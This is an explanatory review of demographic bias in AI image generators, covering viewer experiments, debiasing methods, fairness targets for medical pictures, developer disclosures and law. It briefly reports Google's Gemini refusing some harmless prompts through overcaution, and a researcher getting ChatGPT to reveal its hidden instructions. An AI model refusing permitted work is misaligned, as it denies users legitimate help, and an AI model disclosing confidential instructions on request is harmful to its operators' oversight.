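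Glickman and Sharot found that pictures of white people can shift judgements further towards white people. They generated pictures of financial managers with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 85% showed white men. In each of 100 rounds, participants saw photographs of a man and a woman from each of three races (white, Asian and Black) and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. A control group viewed abstract patterns instead.

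| Participants saw | Chose white men, before | Chose white men, after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated financial managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The choice of white men rose by 7 percentage points relative to the control group, an effect of almost half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). The experiment had 100 participants, apparently 50 in each group, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13 points. Gender doesn't explain the whole change, because participants who saw the managers also chose white people of either sex more often, up from 47.3% to 52.6%. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

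Abstract patterns are a weak control, however. Participants who had just seen a long series of white men described as financial managers could easily have guessed what the researchers expected. A third group shown a balanced set of managers would have helped separate the effect of the skew from the effect of seeing managers at all.

The largest set of experiments found no harmful effect, although it tested gender rather than race. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 1,881 Americans in three studies. Participants believed they were testing a new image model. Most saw pictures made by Stable Diffusion XL in spring 2024, four for each of 12 jobs. Six jobs were stereotypically male, such as physicist, and six were stereotypically female, such as nurse. An Implicit Association Test then measured how much more quickly participants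 paired brilliance with men than with women.

In the first study, people who saw only pictures of objects, such as DVDs, scored 0.20 on this test. Those who saw each job done only by the stereotypical sex scored 0.18, and those who saw a milder version of the stereotype scored 0.15. The stereotyped pictures did not increase bias, and an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations is unlikely given the confidence intervals.

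Pictures that reversed the stereotype, with female physicists and male nurses, seemed at first to reduce bias, but this result weakened, as the table shows. A positive d means less bias after the reversed pictures than after the objects.

| Study | People analysed | Score after objects | Score after reversed pictures | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 833 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 523 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
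| 3 | 525 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

The three differences, weighted by sample size, average about 0.11 standard deviations, which chance could explain. In the second study, the reversed pictures produced a lower score than taking the test without pictures, though the difference was only just significant (P = .049). Sim and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage of diversity policies in February 2025 may have weakened the effect in the third study, but they have no direct evidence for this.

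Mucher and colleagues wrongly cite the paper as showing that exposure to biased AI output measurably increases implicit bias. The stereotyped pictures in the study had no such effect.

The conflict with the financial manager experiment may be smaller than it looks. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of one job and then asked about that job. Sim and colleagues showed pictures of 12 jobs and then tested a general association between men and intelligence, which is probably much harder to change with 48 pictures. A viewer could easily learn that financial managers tend to be white men without changing any wider belief about race or sex.

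### Evidence from image searches

Smith and colleagues cite studies of image searches to support the claim that generated pictures can alter beliefs about real groups. One of these, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), describes a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative American sample. Of 450 recruits, 423 completed the task. Some searched Google Images for pictures of 22 jobs, and others searched Google News for written descriptions of them. They then rated how strongly they associated each job with men or women. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. People who searched for pictures ended up with stronger gender associations than people who searched for text.

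One likely reason is that pictures show a person's apparent sex, which text can leave out. The pictures were also skewed toward men. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is all men, Guilbeault and colleagues found an average male bias of 0.15 (about 58% men) in Google Images and 0.08 (about 54% men) in census data across 685 occupations.

This is good evidence that pictures can affect beliefs more than text does. It is weaker evidence about the effect of skew, because the experiment did not compare skewed pictures with representative ones. The experiment was also about gender, which nearly every picture of a person shows and many job titles already suggest, so the effect of race could be smaller or larger.

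Another experiment, *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022), included a hiring decision. According to Sim and colleagues, people who saw more stereotyped search results favoured men more than people who saw less stereotyped ones. They add that stereotyped results in this research did not change people's thinking, so the less stereotyped pictures may have reduced a bias that participants already had. AlDahoul and colleagues' results for the white share of professions fit the same explanation. If this explanation is right, skewed pictures do harm mainly by maintaining existing beliefs, and an experiment that measures only increases in bias would miss that effect.

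### Does the shift last?

Participants in the financial manager experiment repeated the task right after seeing the pictures, and those in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments gave their estimates in the same session. Neither result shows what people would believe a week later. Sim and colleagues retested some participants after about ten weeks, but their stereotyped pictures hadn't increased bias, so the retest can't show how long an increase would last.

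Repeated exposure might matter more than any single session. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw the answer of an AI that was biased towards "sad". The share of "sad" answers they gave before seeing the AI's rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Bias can evidently build up with repetition, but these participants saw explicit answers to one narrow question hundreds of times in a row, while someone who scrolls past a picture of a doctor gets no explicit answer.

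Scientific American describes an experiment in which people kept repeating a fake diagnostic AI's errors after they stopped using it. This experiment also involved advice rather than pictures.

Sim and colleagues found that more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views, with a correlation of about 0.2 for hostile sexism in the second study. The generators may have influenced these views, but people who hold them may also be more likely to use generators, or a third factor such as age could explain both.

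### Medical care and careers

None of these experiments tested doctors, medical students or patients, and none used medical pictures. The dermatologists who viewed pictures from DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 only had to name the disease, so their answers don't show whether such pictures affect treatment. The claim that skewed medical pictures worsen care is therefore still an inference.

Skewed pictures of diseased skin more plausibly affect what viewers believe than skewed pictures of surgeons do. Teachers show students pictures of a rash so they will recognise it later, and a student who has seen it only on light skin may well miss it on dark skin. This can happen without any change in the student's stereotypes. Diagnostic software trained mostly on light skin tends to have the same weakness, but students, unlike the software, also learn from patients and colleagues.

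A direct test would be feasible. Researchers could give students the same lecture, randomly assign them to see generated pictures of either light skin only or several skin tones, and test them on real photographs a month later. The pictures would have to show the disease accurately on every skin tone.

The effect on careers is equally uncertain. Mucher and colleagues open their paper with an imagined schoolgirl who asks an AI for pictures of a lawyer, sees only white men, and concludes that lawyers don't look like her. The experiments on generated faces tested adults and did not measure anyone's ambitions, so they don't show whether this plausible example happens. AlDahoul and colleagues refer to research on role models and on stereotype threat, the theory that awareness of a negative stereotype about one's group can impair performance. Applying that research to generated pictures assumes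 that a few of them can influence a child as much as real people and years of other media do.

The closest evidence on decisions about other people's careers comes from a study of AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applications for 16 occupations with a simulated AI that favored candidates of certain races, and its recommendations changed their decisions. Unlike a recommendation, a picture of a typical manager doesn't tell the viewer which candidate to choose.

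### Can pictures of ageing affect health?

Martens and colleagues make a stronger claim about older people. They write that positive images of ageing in traditional media lead to better health and even longer life, and that negative ones can do the opposite. Their own study can't support this because it did not measure the pictures' effect on viewers.

The claim seems to use "image" to mean both a picture and an idea. One of the works cited for the health benefits is *Longevity increased by positive self-perceptions of aging*, a 2002 paper by Levy and colleagues. As its title indicates, it concerns how older people regard their own ageing, not the pictures they look at. Even if a positive attitude does prolong life, generated pictures would affect lifespan this way only if they changed that attitude substantially and for years.

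The direction of any effect is also unclear. If positive pictures improve health, DALL·E 3's unusually cheerful older people might even do some good.

### Harm without a change of belief

Researchers call it a representational harm when a group is depicted unfairly or left out. Sim and colleagues describe this harm partly through its effect on people's beliefs, so establishing it would depend partly on the kind of evidence discussed above. But there are good reasons to count some unfair depictions and omissions as harms even if they change nobody's beliefs.

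A hospital might illustrate all its leaflets with an image generator and never show a Black patient. Every reader may know that the hospital treats Black people, but the leaflets still present its patients as a group that doesn't include them, and a Black patient has reason to object. Demeaning pictures are similar to insults, which can wrong a person even when no listener believes them. A charity that depicts African children only as hungry and helpless treats them with less respect than it treats other children, whatever its donors conclude.

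Unequal service is a more tangible harm. If the prompt "a doctor" gives a white user someone who looks like them on the first try, but a Black user has to specify race and then correct the result, the product works less well for the Black user. Disabled people in focus groups described this kind of extra work.

People also object to such pictures. Smith and colleagues report that participants in interviews and focus groups recognised stereotypes of race, age and disability, and described them as disparaging or socially harmful. When Sim and colleagues asked 525 people to choose a policy for generated pictures of men and women at work, only 1.3% preferred pictures that exaggerate existing gender gaps.

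It is fair to object to condemning a single picture of a white doctor, since every picture of one person leaves out everybody else and almost any picture would then count as harmful. The objection is weaker against a pattern, such as the one in Balestri's audit, where nobody in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's pictures was labelled Black. A user who makes one picture can't see that pattern and has little control over it. The developer and organisations that publish hundreds of pictures can see it, so they bear more of the responsibility.

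On this view, an audit can be direct evidence of harm without an experiment on viewers, but it can't show how serious the harm is. An absence that a patient notices in a hospital leaflet probably matters more than the same absence in a thousand pictures that nobody looks at.

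## Which remedies work, and what should a fair medical picture show?

Users and developers can intervene at several points between the training data and the finished picture. Most remedies change who appears, but they differ in cost and in how well they handle unfamiliar prompts. All of them require someone to decide which people the pictures should show.

### Naming the person in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to state the person's race, sex or age in the prompt. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a test in which researchers asked DALL·E 2 for ophthalmologists of a particular race or sex, and all 40 pictures matched the request. That result suggests the true failure rate is probably below about 7%. Scenes with two people are harder, as researchers found when they asked Midjourney for Black doctors treating white children.

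Smith and colleagues call this kind of remedy a superficial patch because it leaves the model's associations in place and makes users responsible for fairness. That is a good objection to relying on the remedy in a product with millions of users, but it matters less for a medical publisher, who usually has to describe the picture in detail anyway.

The Association of Health Care Journalists also suggests adding words such as "diverse" or "multicultural" to the prompt, but how the picture shows diversity then depends on the model. Naming each person's characteristics is safer and lets an editor check the picture against the request.

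### Rewriting the prompt automatically

Prompt rewriting can add these details automatically. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* explains how a product might expand "a group of pedestrians" into a description that includes "a diverse group of pedestrians".

In July 2022, OpenAI added an automatic correction to DALL·E 2 for prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender. It was meant to make the pictures reflect the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. If that compares two percentages, the earlier was at most about 8%, but the later could be anything from a few per cent to 100%. The May 2023 audit of surgeons suggests the correction fell well short of its aim, since only 22.6% of DALL·E 2's surgeons were not white, compared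 with about 89% of the world's population.

OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts for DALL·E 3. In an early trial, pictures of people had shown mainly young white women, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to ask for more varied people. It also tried adding a second language model to revise the prompt again. The table shows how well each combination did what OpenAI wanted in October 2023. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

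| Second rewriting step | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, which achieved about a fifth of the best combination's improvement. It described the choice as a compromise between performance, speed and user experience.

Conitzer and Leben published some of the instructions in an article for Oxford's AI ethics institute. In December 2023, Leben got ChatGPT to repeat its hidden instructions to specify each person's descent and gender and to use all descents with "EQUAL probability". The examples were "Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian, White". Since "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing, choosing equally from this list would make a third of the people white and none of them East Asian.

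OpenAI had removed the rule by January 2024, so the rule can't easily explain why 90% of DALL·E 3's intensive care doctors were non-white in Choi and colleagues' audit that summer. Even if the rule had still applied, an even draw from the examples would have made only about 67% non-white. OpenAI may have used other instructions by then, or different ones in different products. By contrast, in a test OpenAI itself reported in March 2025, 90% of the individuals DALL·E 3 drew were white. Different prompts may explain part of the gap.

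Rewriting prompts can also add errors. Early versions of DALL·E 3's system sometimes put people into scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. Also, when a prompt described a guitarist as Asian and didn't give a violinist's race, the violinist tended to look Asian too.

*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a complaint from a developer who had asked for a picture of a child named Kate cooking with friends. The automatically rewritten prompt gave the children five different ethnic identities. The article also cites a Microsoft study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures. Automatic rewriting reduced DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%. That figure is for rewriting in general, so it doesn't show how much harm the demographic details did.

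In medicine, the best evidence for rewriting prompts comes from O'Malley and colleagues' pictures of psoriasis. Adding a random skin colour to the prompt didn't make the pictures fully match the American survey, but the improvement was considerable for a method that requires no training.

### Gemini's historical errors

In early February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people. According to Africa Is a Country, some showed German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian, and Vikings as Black. Google suspended the feature about three weeks after its launch. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

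Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. Google had also intended Gemini to follow requests for a specific type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog". Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't specify in his account whether the tuning changed the model, the prompts or both.

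A historically wrong picture doesn't prove that a developer added a diversity rule. Midjourney drew Black colonisers for "British Empire colonizes Africa", and a Black King Leopold II of Belgium when asked to show him colonising the Congo. The place names are a likely cause, because the model may associate them with Black people.

The same uncertainty applies to the male patients that Adobe's and Meta's generators drew with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. This looks like Gemini's mistake of adding variety where the subject rules it out, and Wiegand and colleagues suspected overcorrection. But a model that didn't recognise the word "eclampsia" could make the same error by drawing its usual mix of patients. Adobe's and Meta's patients were about evenly split between men and women across all the diseases, so roughly equal numbers for eclampsia would be consistent with either explanation.

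Asking for "a pregnant patient with eclampsia" could separate the explanations. If the model had only failed to recognise the disease, it should then draw women, but a crude rule that assigned sex at random might still produce men. The rewritten prompts would be more direct evidence. Whatever the cause, rewriting could also correct the error. A language model may have learned who gets a disease even if the image model was trained on few pictures of it, and it could add "pregnant woman" to the prompt.

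### Guidance towards a randomly chosen group

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, changed neither the prompt nor the trained model. Their method adds another term to the guidance formula and works in three steps:

1. The program checks whether the prompt mentions an occupation in a lookup table.
2. It chooses a group at random, using probabilities set in advance, such as 50% women and 50% men.
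3. As it removes the noise, it steers the picture towards that group and away from the other.

Over many pictures, the shares should approach the chosen probabilities, unless the steering works better for one group. If it always succeeds for men but only 80% of the time for women, an even draw will produce 40% women.

Friedrich and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 150 occupations. They counted a result as fair if women made up 46% to 54% of the people. The median share of women was outside this range for both the mostly female and the mostly male occupations. They report that their method, Fair Diffusion, brought the gender proportions into that range. Their definition of fairness covers only one attribute with two groups, and they acknowledge that controlling several attributes at once is harder.

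Because the method relies on a lookup table, it doesn't work for occupations nobody has listed, as Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*. The table's main attraction for medicine is that it could set different demographic shares for different diseases, including 100% women for eclampsia. Smith and colleagues add that methods of this kind take longer to produce each picture because they require extra calculations at every step.

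### Fine-tuning to chosen shares

Shen and colleagues instead trained the correction into the model. The model generates a batch of pictures, and a classifier estimates how likely each face is to belong to each group. The program then works out how the batch could match the target shares with the least change to the pictures. If eight of ten people look male and the target is an even split, it will tend to pick the men whose faces the classifier finds most ambiguous. Training reduces a combined penalty:

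L = L_align + λ_img · L_img + λ_face · L_face

L_align penalises faces that don't match their assigned group. L_img penalises other differences from the picture the original model would have made, and L_face penalises unrealistic faces. The two λ values set the weights of L_img and L_face.

Shen and colleagues report that retraining the model markedly reduced gender and racial bias in pictures of occupations, even for prompts with unfamiliar styles and settings. They could also set the age distribution to 75% young and 25% old while balancing gender and race. Retraining only the text encoder worked well and did less harm to picture quality. Training just five "soft tokens", lists of numbers that act like extra words at the start of the prompt, was enough to reduce gender bias.

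The method has limitations for medical pictures. It adjusts only the largest face in a picture, so in a set of consultation scenes it could balance the doctors and leave the patients unchanged. If there is no face, as in a close-up of a rash, it doesn't adjust the person's group at all. The model also learns from the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier recognises few Latino faces, for example, the model would learn to draw only the kind of Latino person the classifier recognises.

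### Editing the weights directly

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) changes the weights that connect the words of a prompt to the picture. It calculates the new weights with a formula, so it doesn't need the repeated training that fine-tuning requires. The table shows how far the gender balance was from an even split for seven occupations, before and after editing. A score of 0 means equal numbers of women and men, and 1 means everyone has the same gender. TIME is an earlier editing method.

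| Occupation | Original Stable Diffusion | TIME | Unified Concept Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Secretary | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Cashier | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Cleaner | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Assistant | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Attendant | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Unified Concept Editing reduced the average imbalance score across the seven occupations from 0.52 to 0.18. TIME reduced it only to 0.45 and made three of the occupations less balanced. Nurses remained skewed after either edit. A score of 0.39 corresponds to a split of about 70 to 30.

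Edits to many concepts can interfere with one another. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that as the number of edits grew, earlier methods became much less reliable and did more damage to concepts they were not meant to change. The paper's method could edit up to 300 concepts with little effect on others. A general medical library might need more than that, since it would have to cover every disease and job title with a skewed default.

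It is difficult to say which of these methods is best. Smith and colleagues found no standard test for comparing them, and the code for some important methods isn't available. They recommend measuring the reduction in bias together with picture quality, how well the picture follows the prompt, performance on new concepts, and side effects.

### Better training data

Better data would address the cause of the skew, but selecting that data can introduce a new skew. OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from DALL·E 2's training set. Models trained on the filtered pictures sometimes generated more men and fewer women, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters, partly to reduce this bias.

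Retraining a large model is also expensive, but pictures of disease on dark skin may require new data, because the other remedies mostly select among things the model can already draw.

Commercial developers can combine several remedies, which may help some groups more than others. In OpenAI's test from March 2025, the GPT-4o generator drew a smaller share of white people than DALL·E 3. The Black share rose from 0% to 19%, but the East Asian share fell from 7% to 2%, and the Southeast Asian share was 0% for both. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the change came from the new model rather than from deliberate corrections. It planned to add more diverse examples in later training.

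### Which people should the pictures show?

These methods can aim for almost any demographic mix, so their success depends on the target chosen. *FairGen* (2025), another method that steers the picture during generation, can maintain any distribution its user specifies. The paper leaves the definition of a fair distribution out of its scope because it may depend on how the pictures are used.

Conitzer and Leben illustrate the choice with 100 pictures of American doctors. Dividing the pictures equally among the five racial groups in the census would make 20 of the doctors Black. Matching the population would make 14 Black, and matching the medical profession would make 6. With no correction, the number might be even lower.

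**Equal shares** are appealing when a prompt gives no place or context, because no group becomes the default. They also require no population statistics. But the result depends on the choice of groups, as the instruction with both "Caucasian" and "White" shows. Conitzer and Leben object that equal shares could give a fifth of the pictures to a group that makes up 1% of the population.

**The local population** is a better guide for pictures of ordinary people in a particular place. A hospital's patients can then expect to see people like themselves. OpenAI has said that it eventually wants pictures from vague prompts to suit the user's location, but the user and the audience may be in different countries. A designer in Geneva making a leaflet for a clinic in Nairobi would get pictures that reflect Geneva's population.

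If a picture is supposed to show who gets a disease, the natural reference is the people who have it. But good data aren't always available, and records of diagnosed patients can reflect doctors' mistakes. If doctors often miss eczema on dark skin, people with dark skin will be underrepresented in the records, and pictures based on those records will make eczema look rarer among them than it is.

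**Coverage of all skin tones** sets a minimum number of pictures for each tone, however common that tone is. It suits teaching, because students need to recognise a disease in every patient they might meet. It makes little sense for portraits of surgeons, where skin tone has no diagnostic value.

Whichever target a publisher chooses, the pictures should be equally good for every group. Smith and colleagues call this performance parity. A set with the right number of dark-skinned patients still fails this standard if their rashes are the wrong colour.

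### Three medical examples

Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that is most common in people with African ancestry, and the great majority of American patients are Black. A set of patient pictures for an American publisher would therefore be misleading if it gave equal shares to the five census groups, which would make 20% of the patients Black, or if it matched the American population, which would make 14% Black.

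The best reference for pictures of sickle cell disease is the population of patients who have it. The disease also occurs in people from India, the Middle East and the Mediterranean, and the text or some of the pictures should make this clear. Otherwise, readers might conclude that only Black people get it. The publisher should also check the rest of the book. If Black people appear in the chapter on sickle cell disease but not in those on asthma or pregnancy, the sickle cell pictures, though accurate, add to the impression that white patients are the norm.

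A leaflet with one picture can't match any population. If the hospital picks the person at random from a population where a group has a 13% share, the leaflet will leave that group out 87% of the time. Even four random pictures will probably leave it out:

(1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 0.57

If each picture has a 13% chance of showing someone from a particular group, a leaflet with four randomly chosen pictures will leave the group out 57% of the time, even though the selection is unbiased. It would take 22 random pictures to have a 95% chance of including the group at least once. A hospital can avoid this problem by planning its pictures as a collection. In a series of four-picture leaflets, showing someone from the group in one picture in about every second leaflet would bring the group's share close to 13%.

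This also means that nobody can judge a single leaflet by the share of each group it shows. If a leaflet shows four people, including one from the group puts its share 12 percentage points too high, and including none puts it 13 points too low. But if the hospital leaves the group out of a whole series, it has made a choice it could easily have avoided.

A set of rash photographs has a different purpose, which is to teach students. If a lecturer chose 18 pictures to match the American skin colour survey, only two or three would show the four darkest steps of its ten-step scale. If the lecturer instead chose three pictures for each of the six Fitzpatrick types, six would show the two darkest, types V and VI. The scales don't correspond exactly, but the Fitzpatrick set would give students more practice with dark skin. A third picture of a rash on dark skin is likely to teach them more than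 a sixteenth on light skin.

Showing a variety of patients is worthwhile only if the pictures are accurate, and Adobe Firefly's varied pictures of skin conditions rarely were. Real photographs are safer for teaching diagnosis until an expert has checked and approved a generated picture.

### A target needs a pass mark

Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", which sets an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which also specifies how much deviation from it is acceptable. A developer with only a target can report that bias fell from 40 points to 30, but can't say whether the model is now fair enough to use. Smith and colleagues consider a target sufficient for exploratory research, but want a threshold whenever someone claims to have achieved fairness or certifies a product.

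Fair Diffusion's range of 46% to 54% women is close to such a pass mark. Smith and colleagues list the work as an example of threshold fairness in one place, but write elsewhere that it lacks a concrete acceptance band. This inconsistency may arise partly because a range isn't a full decision rule unless it also allows for chance variation.

If a model draws women half the time in the long run, the share of women in a sample of 100 pictures will still fall outside 46% to 54% about 37% of the time. With 1,000 pictures, that drops to about 1%. A sound rule therefore has to set the number of pictures as well as the range. A cautious buyer could also require the whole margin of error to lie within the range, so that a skewed model is unlikely to pass a small test by luck.

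Meeting a numerical target doesn't show that the target is fair. Smith and colleagues warn that a model can reach a 50–50 split and still serve one group badly. For example, a set of medical pictures could have equal numbers of men and women but show all the women as nurses.

### What developers now disclose

OpenAI published detailed figures on race, gender and skin tone for the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025. It also said that the model should follow a user's explicit description of a person, even if the result is historically inaccurate.

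OpenAI's more recent documents contain no comparable figures. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, covers prohibited content and the risk of biological misuse. The system card for version 2.5, from September, reports results separately for hate, sexual content, violence and other categories, but not for who appears when a prompt leaves race or gender unspecified. OpenAI may still measure this internally. Publishing the results would let buyers check whether the work OpenAI promised in 2025 has made a difference.

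Conitzer and Leben also argue that companies should be open about the instructions. When people can read a rule, they can find its faults, and companies can learn from one another's practices. For example, outsiders could have immediately spotted that the list had two words for white people.

### American law and the "woke AI" order

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cited altered pictures of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings as an example of what it opposed. The order required federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and the White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025. As written, the order concerns government purchases and does not regulate which people private hospitals or publishers show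 in their pictures.

The order's example is a real fault, since a picture of the Founding Fathers should not change their race. But a doctor can be of any race, so the example doesn't show that a varied set of doctors is inaccurate. Drawing only white doctors is also an error, because it misrepresents the profession.

Mucher and colleagues raise constitutional objections to rules that would require demographic balance. They point out that the Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional" in its 2023 decision on Harvard's admissions. They also argue that a public institution could violate free speech if it required AI companies to meet demographic targets, because this might force the companies to express a message they didn't choose. Such a requirement would have to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest.

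The comparison with university admissions is imperfect because admissions distribute places among real applicants, while a generated person has nothing to gain or lose. Mucher and colleagues make a similar distinction when they defend audits, which classify people by race only to investigate bias. The free speech argument is stronger, but it concerns requirements imposed on others. A company that chooses its own target, or a hospital that chooses pictures for its own leaflet, isn't forcing anyone else to speak.

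Mucher and colleagues think public buyers would face less legal risk if they asked for measurements. Courts have blocked rules that made companies judge whether their content was harmful, but in a 2025 Texas case a court let stand a requirement that platforms disclose how they use algorithms. An audit could similarly report how a model's output compares with census figures and leave the buyer to decide what is fair. This is a reasonable reading of the cases, though they concerned online platforms, not image generators.

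### European rules

The European Union's AI Act is broader, but *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* argued in May 2024 that it did too little about medical pictures. The Act's strictest requirements on data quality and bias apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices. General image generators have lighter obligations, such as transparency, and the most powerful models have additional duties.

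The article recommended extending the high-risk rules on bias to image generators, especially for health topics. It also recommended an easy way for users to report medical stereotypes to the authorities, and labels on AI-generated pictures in the media and higher education. A label would show students that a picture of a rash isn't a photograph of a real patient, but not whether the rash is accurate, so experts would still need to review medical pictures.

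### Advice for medical publishers

A publisher can do much of this without waiting for new laws or better models:

- **Choose the reference before making the pictures.** Use the patients for a picture of who gets a disease, the local population for general health information, and coverage of skin tones for teaching visible signs. Write down the source and the acceptable deviation.
- **Describe the people directly.** State the sex, age and skin tone where they matter, and give every person in a scene a separate description. Then check that the picture has kept each description with the right person.
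- **Treat diagnostic pictures as medical evidence.** Use a real photograph where possible. If only a generated picture is available, ask a specialist who knows how the disease looks on that skin tone to check it.
- **Count across the whole collection.** Look at who appears as doctor and patient, and whether captions name race only for people who aren't white. Include pictures of old and disabled people in ordinary roles as well.
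- **Keep the production record.** Save the prompt, the model version, the date and the rejected pictures. OpenAI's programming interface also returns the rewritten prompt, according to Popular AI, which can show whether an unexpected detail came from the rewriting or from the image model.
- **Label generated pictures.** Put the label next to the picture, where readers will still see it if someone copies the page into a lecture.
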